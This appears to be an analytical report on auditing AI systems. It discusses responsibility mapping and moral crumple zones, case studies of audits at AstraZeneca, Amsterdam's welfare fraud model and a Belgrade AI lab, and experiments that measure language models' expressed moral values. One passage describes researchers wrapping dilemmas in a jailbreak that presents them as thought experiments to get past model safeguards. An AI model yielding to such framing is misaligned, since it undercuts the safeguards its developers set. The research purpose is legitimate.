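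An announced error rate also makes it harder to excuse errors as unavoidable. Nissenbaum complained that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody has to answer. Cooper and colleagues update the complaint with an imaginary skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing. Its developers can call each misdiagnosis an expected error, and if accuracy drops sharply in use, they can call the drop a bug. The list of intervention points includes checking whether an alert goes off when a system's decisions fall outside a tolerance the organisation set in advance. If the model crosses that limit, the head of model risk has a specific breach to explain.

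Luciano Floridi, a co-author of the main auditing papers, offered another reply in 2016. It addresses harms that result from the combined actions of many people and machines, even if none of those actions is wrong in itself. Floridi proposed treating every agent that causally contributed to the harm as fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, while allowing for exceptions. The proposal borrows from strict liability in law, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for the damage a defective product does even if it took every care. It is meant to give everyone involved a reason to prevent further harm.

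Floridi's rule would serve the lender's applicants well as a way to decide who must explain the damage and help repair it. The data scientists and the credit committee could no longer ignore how their choices combine. As a theory of blame, the rule seems harsh, since a junior employee who cleaned some of the data could end up fully responsible for thousands of refusals. Matthias wanted to avoid that injustice. The rule also needs very good records, because a causal contribution is enough to make someone responsible and an error in the map would put the burden on the wrong person.

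### The person nearest the machine

The map names a person for every human override, and this creates a different danger, because that person may be blamed for the system's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike the crumple zone, which protects the driver, this harms the operator and protects the technology's reputation.

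Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

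The evidence here comes from accident reports and press coverage, mostly American, so it bears on public blame, not legal liability. Operators do not always get the blame. When overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had by then spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. This is some reason to think a good audit trail, available early, could protect operators from blame.

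A log that records too little could make a scapegoat of the person operating the system. For example, a loan officer may have two minutes per case and see a score but no reasons for it. If the log records only that the officer "reviewed" the refusal, the lender can easily blame the officer. Mökander and colleagues mention schemes in which a human operator can either intervene or take responsibility for harmful outputs, and such schemes are fair only if the operator has a real chance to intervene. The log should therefore also record what the officer could see, how much time the officer had and whether managers discouraged overrides. The AIhub essay adds that operators correct many errors before any harm occurs, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable. A record of successful overrides would correct that impression and show developers where the model goes wrong.

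### Records without power

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions the assumption that people who can see into a system can govern it. It describes ten limits of transparency, several of which would affect the lender's audit. A company can release so many documents that nobody finds the important one. Even the complete code and data show a changing system at only one moment. Openness can also leave individuals to find and interpret information that they lack the time or training to use. Most seriously, exposing a problem achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it and the company does not mind the embarrassment.

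Mökander and colleagues can answer much of this. They do not want full transparency, partly because it would threaten privacy and trade secrets. Under their scheme, a professional auditor reads the records so the borrower does not have to, and continuous monitoring tracks changes.

They admit that an imbalance of power may prevent anyone from correcting a flaw even after an audit reveals it, and they want regulators to keep the ultimate authority to impose sanctions. A voluntary audit can identify who was responsible and perhaps produce an explanation, but any sanction has to come from an employer, a regulator or a court. The employer is unlikely to impose one if the bad decision came from the top of the company.

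### Colleague or investigator

Mökander and colleagues expect the auditor to work out suitable methods with the system owner but also to be independent enough to help allocate responsibility when the system fails, which is an awkward combination.

Cooperation helps an audit because the lender's staff know where the weak points are and will talk more freely to someone who is not collecting evidence against them. The list of intervention points therefore includes whistleblowing channels that help the organisation learn without creating a "culture of blame".

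But if the auditor helped design a monitoring test that missed the harm, the auditor belongs on the responsibility map they are drawing. The proposal to revoke an auditor's licence after a failure does not solve this conflict of interest, because an auditor who could lose their licence has a reason to report that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

A better arrangement would give the two jobs to different auditors. One could work with the lender during development and make sure it keeps proper records. After a serious harm, the other, whom the lender had neither chosen nor paid, would use those records to establish who had decided what. Mökander and colleagues suggest a public body to oversee both auditors and system owners, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and it could appoint the second auditor. Someone would have to pay for the second audit, though, and they warn that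 even one audit can burden small companies disproportionately.

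## Case studies: audits inside AstraZeneca, Amsterdam and an AI lab

To find out who decided what, an auditor needs good records, access to them and people willing to answer questions. Three case studies give some idea of how far real organisations can provide these. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca paid an outside firm to audit it against the company's own principles. Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built and tested a model for screening welfare applications, and later helped journalists check the results. In late 2023 a researcher spent three months studying how developers at a small AI lab in Belgrade made their decisions.

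### A process audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles, which said the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Staff wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete commitments. Under "fair", for example, the company promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people and communities equitably. The five principles served as the audit's baseline.

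*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* is based on the 12 months Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent watching the company prepare for and undergo the audit. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some more than once. They took notes instead of recording, so that people would feel comfortable. A non-disclosure agreement prevents them from naming the auditor, which they describe only as a leading professional services firm.

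The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly the work of three or four people full time. The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but they did not test any models or review code, data sets or outputs in any detail. Some employees found this odd. One complained that the meetings covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of the paperwork, adding, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

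The employee had a point, although a process audit can still catch poor practices before they lead to flawed systems. The researchers accept that such an audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about the effects of a self-learning system over time. In their paper, they also do not judge whether any particular project met the five principles. They set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any system behaved.

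One difficulty was deciding what to audit. Internal audit staff wanted a broad definition of AI so that no risk would go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians objected that they were only using standard statistical techniques, and that a broad definition would add paperwork to systems that already worked well. The company eventually stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis.

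That was practical for managers, but it left the company without a complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business areas to suggest suitable projects for closer review. A manager could presumably have kept an embarrassing project out of review by suggesting a different one.

The company's structure also caused problems, because each business area ran its own affairs. Research and development built many of its own models and had a central office to manage data, while the commercial side mostly used analytics software to support other work. People in research typically used "risk" to mean risk to patients, whereas their commercial colleagues meant financial and contractual risk, so two departments could both report that their risks were under control and mean different things. Some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document when the audit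 took place.

The researchers' advice on this problem is somewhat inconsistent. The case study recommends uniform checks of legal compliance across the company, with questions about risk adapted to each area. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), which discusses the same company, says uniform compliance checks are often impractical because laws differ between countries and sectors. It favours a harmonised risk audit of every part of the company instead.

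### Missing data and open questions

The compliance document called for robust, inclusive data, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned the data behind their models. One participant, discussing a system that AstraZeneca had built with an outside partner, answered, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." The participant had already tried and failed to get the data from the partner.

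The company had the same gap as the imaginary lender, whose responsibility map had blank cells where a vendor had made the decisions. If a company applies stricter rules to the models it builds than to those it buys, managers also have a reason to outsource risky projects. The researchers recommend adding ethical criteria to procurement and to contracts with partners, which would at least let the auditor raise these issues before anyone signs.

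The auditors mostly asked open questions rather than using checklists. For example, they asked what evidence could show that a system was "fair" or "robust", then followed up on the answers. One auditor told the researchers that the follow-up questions produced the really rich information. The researchers agree, and warn that checklists can reduce an audit to ticking boxes.

With open questions, though, a different auditor might have pursued different answers and reached different conclusions. A checklist also ensures that certain questions get asked. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a 65-page Dutch guide to profiling algorithms, to which the research organisation contributed technical advice. Users can work through the guide broadly as a checklist, and one of its four areas includes testing and monitoring. An auditor who followed such a list at AstraZeneca would have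 had to ask whether anyone had tested the models for bias, even if the auditor did not test them.

The audit had its clearest effect while people were preparing for it. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up ways to show that they were following them. Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparations took. One felt the need to remind the team that they were doing this because it was right, not because of the audit.

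AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, but the University of Oxford administered it. The researchers disclose this and acknowledge that such an arrangement can create pressure to produce findings the company would like. Three AstraZeneca employees co-wrote the companion paper, which describes the whole team as having "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance. According to a more precise footnote, the employees shaped the programme and the two academics observed it.

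This is mainly a reason to be careful with favourable conclusions, such as the claim that businesses have clear incentives to adopt effective audits. It does not make the observations false, and several of them are unflattering to the company.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran the kind of tests that AstraZeneca's auditors left out. The city had good reason to be nervous, because Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, partly by using an algorithm that created risk profiles. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

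The city had begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model could send fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of applications with real problems.

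Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center also published the magazine's article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

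The journalists asked the city for documents, code and data in January 2023. They were surprised when it complied at once, because they had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam could not legally hand over individual applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

Such openness is probably unusual. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) requested impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities, and eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

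The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each application, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to the inputs. The model scored each application and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation.

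According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated it and a third made the final decision. Even so, a mistaken flag could cause an applicant weeks of worry and a delayed payment.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city had to decide what would count as unfair. openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, the city's general guide, covers various definitions and measures for checking a model for discrimination. For Smart Check, officials chose the *false positive share*, the number of people in a group who are wrongly flagged divided by the group's size. They reasoned that the burden of unjustified investigations should fall evenly across groups.

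Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model. The figures show how much depended on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (flags out of all applicants) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags out of all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (wrong flags out of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags out of applicants with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

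The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by the city's measure, and 70% more likely by the false positive rate. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags against them were more often mistaken.

The 30% and 70% figures differ because the two groups had different proportions of sound applications. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives that proportion, which was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The city's measure divides the wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did deserve investigation. A group with more faulty applications therefore scores better, even if its members with sound applications are just as likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to match the Dutch share of 13.7%,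 non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants with sound applications.

The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only had to re-examine the applications that the model flagged and didn't need a verdict on those it passed. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would probably care more about the false positive rate.

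All of these figures also depend on how investigators decided which applications were worth investigating. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and if past caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could have learned the same bias.

### From the tests to the pilot

The city tested the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the city found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

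The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found a different bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past application had in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among sound applications, they did the reverse. Nationality was not one of the model's 15 inputs, but some of the inputs could be related to it, and the new weights weakened the link between those inputs and a high score. The gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

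Other gaps grew, including the one in false discovery rates, and the model became worse for full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The fairness identity rules out equal rates on every measure when the groups differ and the model makes mistakes, but it does not mean that improving one measure must always worsen another. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

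In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Part of the problem may have been the cut-off. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but the old process had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. A model trained on so many cases that deserved investigation could easily be too suspicious of ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

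The city gives a more favorable account in a project summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. According to the summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and its bias test was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance seems more reliable because they published the totals behind it. However, the city supplied those totals and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

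However, "inconclusive" may be the right word for the pilot's results on bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could not easily distinguish a moderate bias from chance.

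### The clients' objection

Before the pilot, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. In the autumn of 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. The council did not approve, and in March 2022, two months before the city ran its first bias test, it called for an end to the project.

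It had three main objections:

- Some of the proposed variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city resolved the first objection by dropping age and reducing the number of variables. No bias test could have resolved the second objection, because even a perfectly unbiased model would still have processed every applicant's data to catch a few. The third objection also had some merit, since elected city councillors learned about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

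openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development of the algorithm. This is generous, considering that the city accepted the council's advice on variables and ignored its main advice for 20 months. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council altogether. The decision published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the municipality, explains that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly and that a new one was in preparation. It does not mention Smart Check.

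### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and staff could not say with certainty that it met this condition. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink later told councillors that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

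Certainty is too strict a standard, because no test on a limited number of applications could meet it. The caseworkers could not meet it either, but the city then returned to them even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". By the time the journalists published their investigation, the city had several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

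Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city and had once run Bits of Freedom, made a better argument earlier that month. He thought that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. This argument doesn't depend on proving that the model was biased, because even a modest risk isn't worth taking if the model catches no more errors than a caseworker.

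The whole project cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city learned which groups its model and its caseworkers treated worse, which is more than most authorities know. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

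Amsterdam did less well at keeping the public informed. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but does not describe what happened in the pilot. The entry still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Inside an AI lab

AstraZeneca's auditors relied on interviews and documents, and Amsterdam's analysts counted errors. Wu argues in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) that neither kind of method captures the everyday decisions through which developers' values enter a model. To observe some of those decisions, Wu studied a lab belonging to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats, especially from small and developing states. The fieldwork lasted from October to December 2023 and included meetings, interviews and two visits to the lab in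 Belgrade.

The lab was building a system to report on international conferences. The system transcribed the speeches, summarised them and fed the transcripts to a chatbot that could answer questions about the event. In one of the three episodes Wu describes, the developers had to decide what a good summary should contain.

The lab's manager thought of a conference session as a series of conversations, so the lab consulted a linguist, who broke conversations into questions and answers and taught the developers to recognise different types of question. A debater then taught them to treat answers as arguments, each with a key point and supporting facts. The developers instructed the system to extract these from each speaker's remarks. Later, a reporter who had covered the annual Internet Governance Forum for years said she only found it useful to know what was new. The lab made comparing each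 year's discussion with earlier ones part of its research. Wu also wrote a script based on personal experience of how panel discussions usually go.

Nobody in this episode seems to have made what they would call an ethical choice. But a summary built around arguments could leave out a speaker who described a personal experience and cited no facts. A summary designed to favor new points could leave out a small country that repeated the same unmet demand every year, even though the foundation exists partly to help such countries.

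Wu does not test whether the summaries treated anyone unfairly, so these are only possibilities. The episode does show that several people's habits and preferences shaped the system and that a later auditor would have trouble reconstructing their influence from the code.

The manager also worried that the chatbot might retrieve a politician's remark without its context and present a personal opinion as a country's official position. The manager treated this as a performance issue, but it matters to a diplomat who relies on the answer. The chatbot had a button that showed users the passages a response was based on.

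Wu concludes from such cases that every design decision about a model is both technical and ethical. Three episodes from one lab support only the weaker claim that some decisions developers regard as technical have ethical consequences. Wu's claim would also be hard for auditors to use, because treating every decision as ethical gives them no way to choose which ones to examine.

### The ethnographic audit trail

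Wu's remedy is an *ethnographic audit trail*. Software teams already keep logs of who changed which line of code and when. Wu wants a social scientist, ethicist or anthropologist to work inside the lab and keep a second chronological record, of the circumstances behind the important changes. For the conference system, this record might show that the developers asked a linguist and a debater what to summarise, which alternatives they considered and who had the final say.

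Later auditors could use the record as evidence. Wu also hopes it would reveal risks no existing principle covers, and that the observer's presence would encourage developers to discuss ethics. The method would supplement other audits, and Wu thinks it would be most valuable in new, fast-moving or high-stakes fields, such as health and law.

The method was untested when Wu proposed it. An observer cannot record the context of every small change, and needs considerable technical experience to recognise which changes matter. Labs may also refuse to let an observer in. Wu got access partly by being able to write some code, and noticed that more skill brought more trust and access.

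Wu was also a paid intern at the foundation, though the research was part of an independent thesis. An observer who helps to build the system has the same conflict of interest as an auditor who helped to design a failed test. A full record of who shaped the summaries in the conference project would have to include the person who wrote it.

### Fixed principles and late arrivals

Wu makes two general criticisms of ethics-based audits. First, the audits start from a fixed set of abstract principles, so they can miss whatever does not fit those principles. Second, they begin only after developers have built the system, when it is too late to see which alternatives the developers rejected.

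Wu's criticism about principles mostly holds for AstraZeneca, which Wu cites as an example. Wu says the auditor translated each principle into checkable statements, but *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* describes this as the company's own work. That makes the problem worse, because AstraZeneca then supplied both the principles and their interpretation. But the company consulted employees at length before adopting the principles, and the auditors' open questions gave staff some room to raise other concerns.

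The criticism that auditing comes too late is only partly fair to AstraZeneca, because the auditors looked at projects that were developing AI as well as projects that were using it. But they had to reconstruct earlier decisions from documents and people's memories, and they reached the system bought from an outside supplier too late to ask for better access to the data.

Amsterdam is a clear counterexample on timing. The city consulted the clients' representatives while it was still choosing variables, tested the model before it could affect anyone and tested it again during the pilot. It found the problems early enough to act on them. But a good result on past applications did not carry over to new ones, and starting the audit earlier would not have helped.

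The criticism about fixed principles applies better to Amsterdam. The city chose one measure of fairness and corrected the model only for nationality. It later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, so it missed how the model treated parents. But the journalists found this by running the same kind of numerical test on more groups, and someone sitting in on the developers' meetings would probably not have noticed it.

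An ethnographic record might have preserved the discussions that led to a cut-off of 0.56, or shown how officials weighed the Participation Council's call to stop. But it would not have given the council more power, since the city already had the objection in writing.

### How far one case can go

A single case can disprove a general claim. The AstraZeneca case shows that an outside firm can do a process audit of a large, decentralised company, and the Amsterdam case shows that bias tests, expert advice, consultation and an explainable model do not guarantee a fair system. Close observation can also reveal why something went wrong. At AstraZeneca, for example, an employee explained that the data belonged to a partner who would not share it.

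It is much harder to tell from one case whether an audit made a system better. Nobody measured how AstraZeneca's models treated people before and after the audit, or compared the company with a similar one that had not been audited. Amsterdam did have its caseworkers as a benchmark, but the comparison broke down during the pilot.

A single case also cannot establish how common a problem is. The researchers at AstraZeneca expect other large companies with published principles, such as BMW, IBM, Google and Microsoft, to face similar challenges. This is very plausible for bought-in systems, because any company that licenses another company's model may be unable to see the training data. The figure of 2,000 person-hours is less likely to apply elsewhere, since it depends on the company's size and on how little the auditors tested. Interviews with auditors who have worked for many firms are a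 better guide to what usually happens.

The researchers also needed the organisations' cooperation. AstraZeneca had an existing relationship with Oxford, the foundation employed Wu, and Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own data. An organisation that expected an embarrassing result would have been less likely to help, so the problems in these three cases are probably milder than those in organisations nobody has been able to study.

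## Experiments: testing language models with dilemmas, questionnaires and internal measurements

Anyone with an account can put a thousand moral questions to a commercial language model in an afternoon, so researchers can audit one without an invitation from its developer. They have done so with dilemmas and with questionnaires borrowed from psychology. When a developer has published the model itself, researchers have also measured its internal activity.

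Dilemmas and questionnaires yield *expressed values*, the values a reader can find in a model's answers. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. Such answers are easy to collect, but showing that they measure anything stable is much harder.

### From one answer to a value profile

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a survey of short scenes in which somebody behaves badly. In one, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Kirgis instructed the models to rate how wrong the behavior is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and to put the number first.

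A model's output is partly random, so a single answer is weak evidence. Kirgis therefore sent each question to most models ten times, separately, so that earlier questions could not influence later ones. If a model answered 3 seven times and 2 three times, for example, its score for the item would be the average, (7 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 2.7.

Some providers also disclose the probability of each answer, which makes the repetition unnecessary. If the model gives a 70% probability to a rating of 3, 25% to 2 and 4% to 4, the researcher multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the products to get 2.76.

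Suppose people rate the same scene 2.4 on average. The model's score of 2.7 is 0.3 points harsher. The researcher averages these gaps over all the scenes about cruelty to measure how strongly the model objects to cruelty compared with people. The researcher then repeats the calculation for fairness, loyalty and so on to get a value profile, a set of scores for how strongly the model favours each value.

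The profile is simple to calculate, but it also depends on which scenes the researcher picked, who was in the comparison group, and a format that requires a number even where a thoughtful person might ask a question first.

### An early audit by dilemma

Chun and Elkins ran an early test of this kind in *Informed AI Regulation* (2024) and called it an ethics-based audit, citing Mökander and Floridi. They tested eight models: GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Google's Bard, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 and two sizes of Falcon, another open model. They date the research to June 2023, although they list some model versions from that July.

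GPT-4 generated about a hundred dilemmas, and the researchers chose and refined fourteen of them. Each dilemma pitted a moral rule against circumstances that might excuse breaking it. In the first, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from death or disability, and he has just done a job for a business that would be easy to rob. The researchers prompted the model to list the relevant factors, weigh each one and choose.

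Companies had trained these models to avoid such questions, so the researchers put each dilemma inside a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak presented the dilemma as a thought experiment and told the model not to make ethical judgements, even though the experiment was meant to find out what those judgements were. The researchers concede that in a few answers the models estimated what a person would probably do rather than what the person should do.

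GPT-4 gave the most detailed reasoning. On the robbery, it listed 31 points in favour and 37 against, including the guilt the father might feel. Bard listed 20 points in favour and 30 against but called the two sides evenly balanced. The researchers had expected Claude, which Anthropic trained on a written list of principles, to rely on principle more than GPT-4 did, but saw no clear evidence of this.

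They were most troubled by the answers about war, and warned of a possible bias towards "universal obedience to authority". Their results table supports a milder conclusion. Five of the eight models favoured obeying when asked whether a soldier should follow an order that may be illegal, and GPT-4 did so with 51% confidence. Bard and the larger Falcon were at 50% with no decision, and the smaller Falcon refused to answer.

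The researchers also changed the questions to get the models to disagree. Every model opposed the robbery in the first round, so the researchers added more excuses for the father, and they reworded other dilemmas too. This is a reasonable way to bring out differences between models, but it makes the results a poor guide to how the models would judge an ordinary case.

The study had no real baseline for an audit because Chun and Elkins did not say in advance which answers would breach a principle. They wanted to make the models' values explicable, but that is a principle about auditing models. They therefore had no standard for failing a model, even if its answers alarmed them.

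### Moral foundations in 21 models

Kirgis used a survey with a stronger basis in research. It draws on moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. The theory divides people's moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In 2015 Clifford and colleagues wrote scenes that each violate one foundation and gave them to a nationally representative sample of Americans. For example, an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and a man violates sanctity by having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

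Kirgis put 116 of these scenes to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models ranked the foundations by seriousness in roughly the same order as the Americans did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. According to the theory, political liberals show this pattern. The biggest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Kirgis plots the gaps with 95% confidence intervals, but in the text ranks them without giving figures.

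Larger and newer models from nearly every provider were further from the American average than smaller and older ones. Kirgis is right to call this drift only "(possibly) concerning". The paper refers to the survey average as a human baseline, but it is not a standard for auditing models, because nobody has shown that a chatbot should object to disloyalty exactly as much as the average American did in 2015. A company could say that it wanted a model that gives more weight to fairness and less to obedience, and that the survey shows it succeeded.

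The loyalty score may not measure loyalty alone. Kirgis suggests that scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, which companies deliberately train into their models. If so, a low score could mean that a model puts honesty first, and the model might still object strongly to a betrayal that involved lying.

The care scores have a similar problem. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity, so scores within each group should rise and fall together. Scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity did, but care was strongly related to authority and sanctity but not to fairness. Kirgis attributes this to every provider trying hard to prevent toxic output. If he is right, the care score partly measures how thoroughly a company has trained its model to avoid such output.

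Kirgis concludes that the theory is useful for describing models. This is reasonable for the differences between companies, but a foundation may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) illustrates the problem with the survey statement "I worry about the future". When a person agrees with this, it suggests anxiety, because people have a future to worry about. A language model can give the same answer, but psychologists validated the scale on people, and their evidence does not carry over to models.

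### Asking the question backwards

Psychologists have long checked questionnaire answers by wording some items in reverse. Someone who agrees that loyalty matters should disagree that loyalty is overrated. A respondent who agrees with both probably tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

In *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues ran this check on 56 models with 29 questionnaires. In people, scores on the normal and reversed items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, so people who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other. In the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. A tendency to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. If that holds generally, a questionnaire without reversed items mostly measures how readily a model agrees.

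Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, presented the fourteen dilemmas from their 2023 audit to 16 models, mostly from 2025, as proposals to agree or disagree with. One version was "He should rob the store", and another was its negation. Each model answered each version 30 times.

If a model gives a definite and consistent verdict, the rates at which it agrees with the two versions should add up to 100%. The robbery results below follow from the rates Elkins and Chun report.

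| Models | Agreed that he should rob | Agreed that he should not | Sum | Sum over all 14 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 small open models | 52% | 0% | 52% | 46% |
| 8 US commercial models | 40% | 2% | 42% | 92% |
| 4 models from Chinese companies | 25% | 59% | 84% | 116% |

The US models almost never agreed that the repairman should not rob the store, yet they also usually rejected the proposal that he should. They were much more consistent on average across all the dilemmas, although an average can hide errors in opposite directions. The small models mostly disagreed with whatever statement they were given.

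Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "he should not" as support for the robbery, which makes the reversals look very large. By this count, the small models' support for the proposed action rose from 24% to 77% across all the dilemmas when the researchers added the word "not". A respondent who thinks an action is allowed but not required could consistently reject both versions, but this was rare.

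To check the count, two trained people read 198 of the answers, including the models' reasons. Of the 102 answers counted as support, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those argued against it. After weighting to represent the full set of answers, the readers found support for the action in 34% of answers to the plain version and 26% of answers to the negated one. This change is much smaller than the one in the headline figures and in the opposite direction, but it is an average over all the models and comes from a small sample.

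The wording of the prompt may partly explain these results. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree" without being told what they were agreeing with, so "disagree" under a sentence about robbing a store could easily mean disapproval of robbery. This explanation would fit the small models best. Among the answers that people read, the reasons contradicted the verdict in 32% of those from the small models, compared with under 5% of those from the US models. The models also had to give the verdict before the reasons, so the test measured snap judgements.

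The inconsistency is still real, and it differs greatly between models. Elkins and Chun measure it by taking the highest rate of apparent support across four wordings of a dilemma and subtracting the lowest. On this index, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.71. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 for a version that doesn't. Two of the wordings changed more than the negation, for instance by mentioning the daughter, so the index measures sensitivity to framing in general.

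With little extra effort, an auditor can ask every question both ways and report the gap between the results next to the score. If that gap is bigger than the difference in score between two companies' models, the auditor has not found a difference in the models' values.

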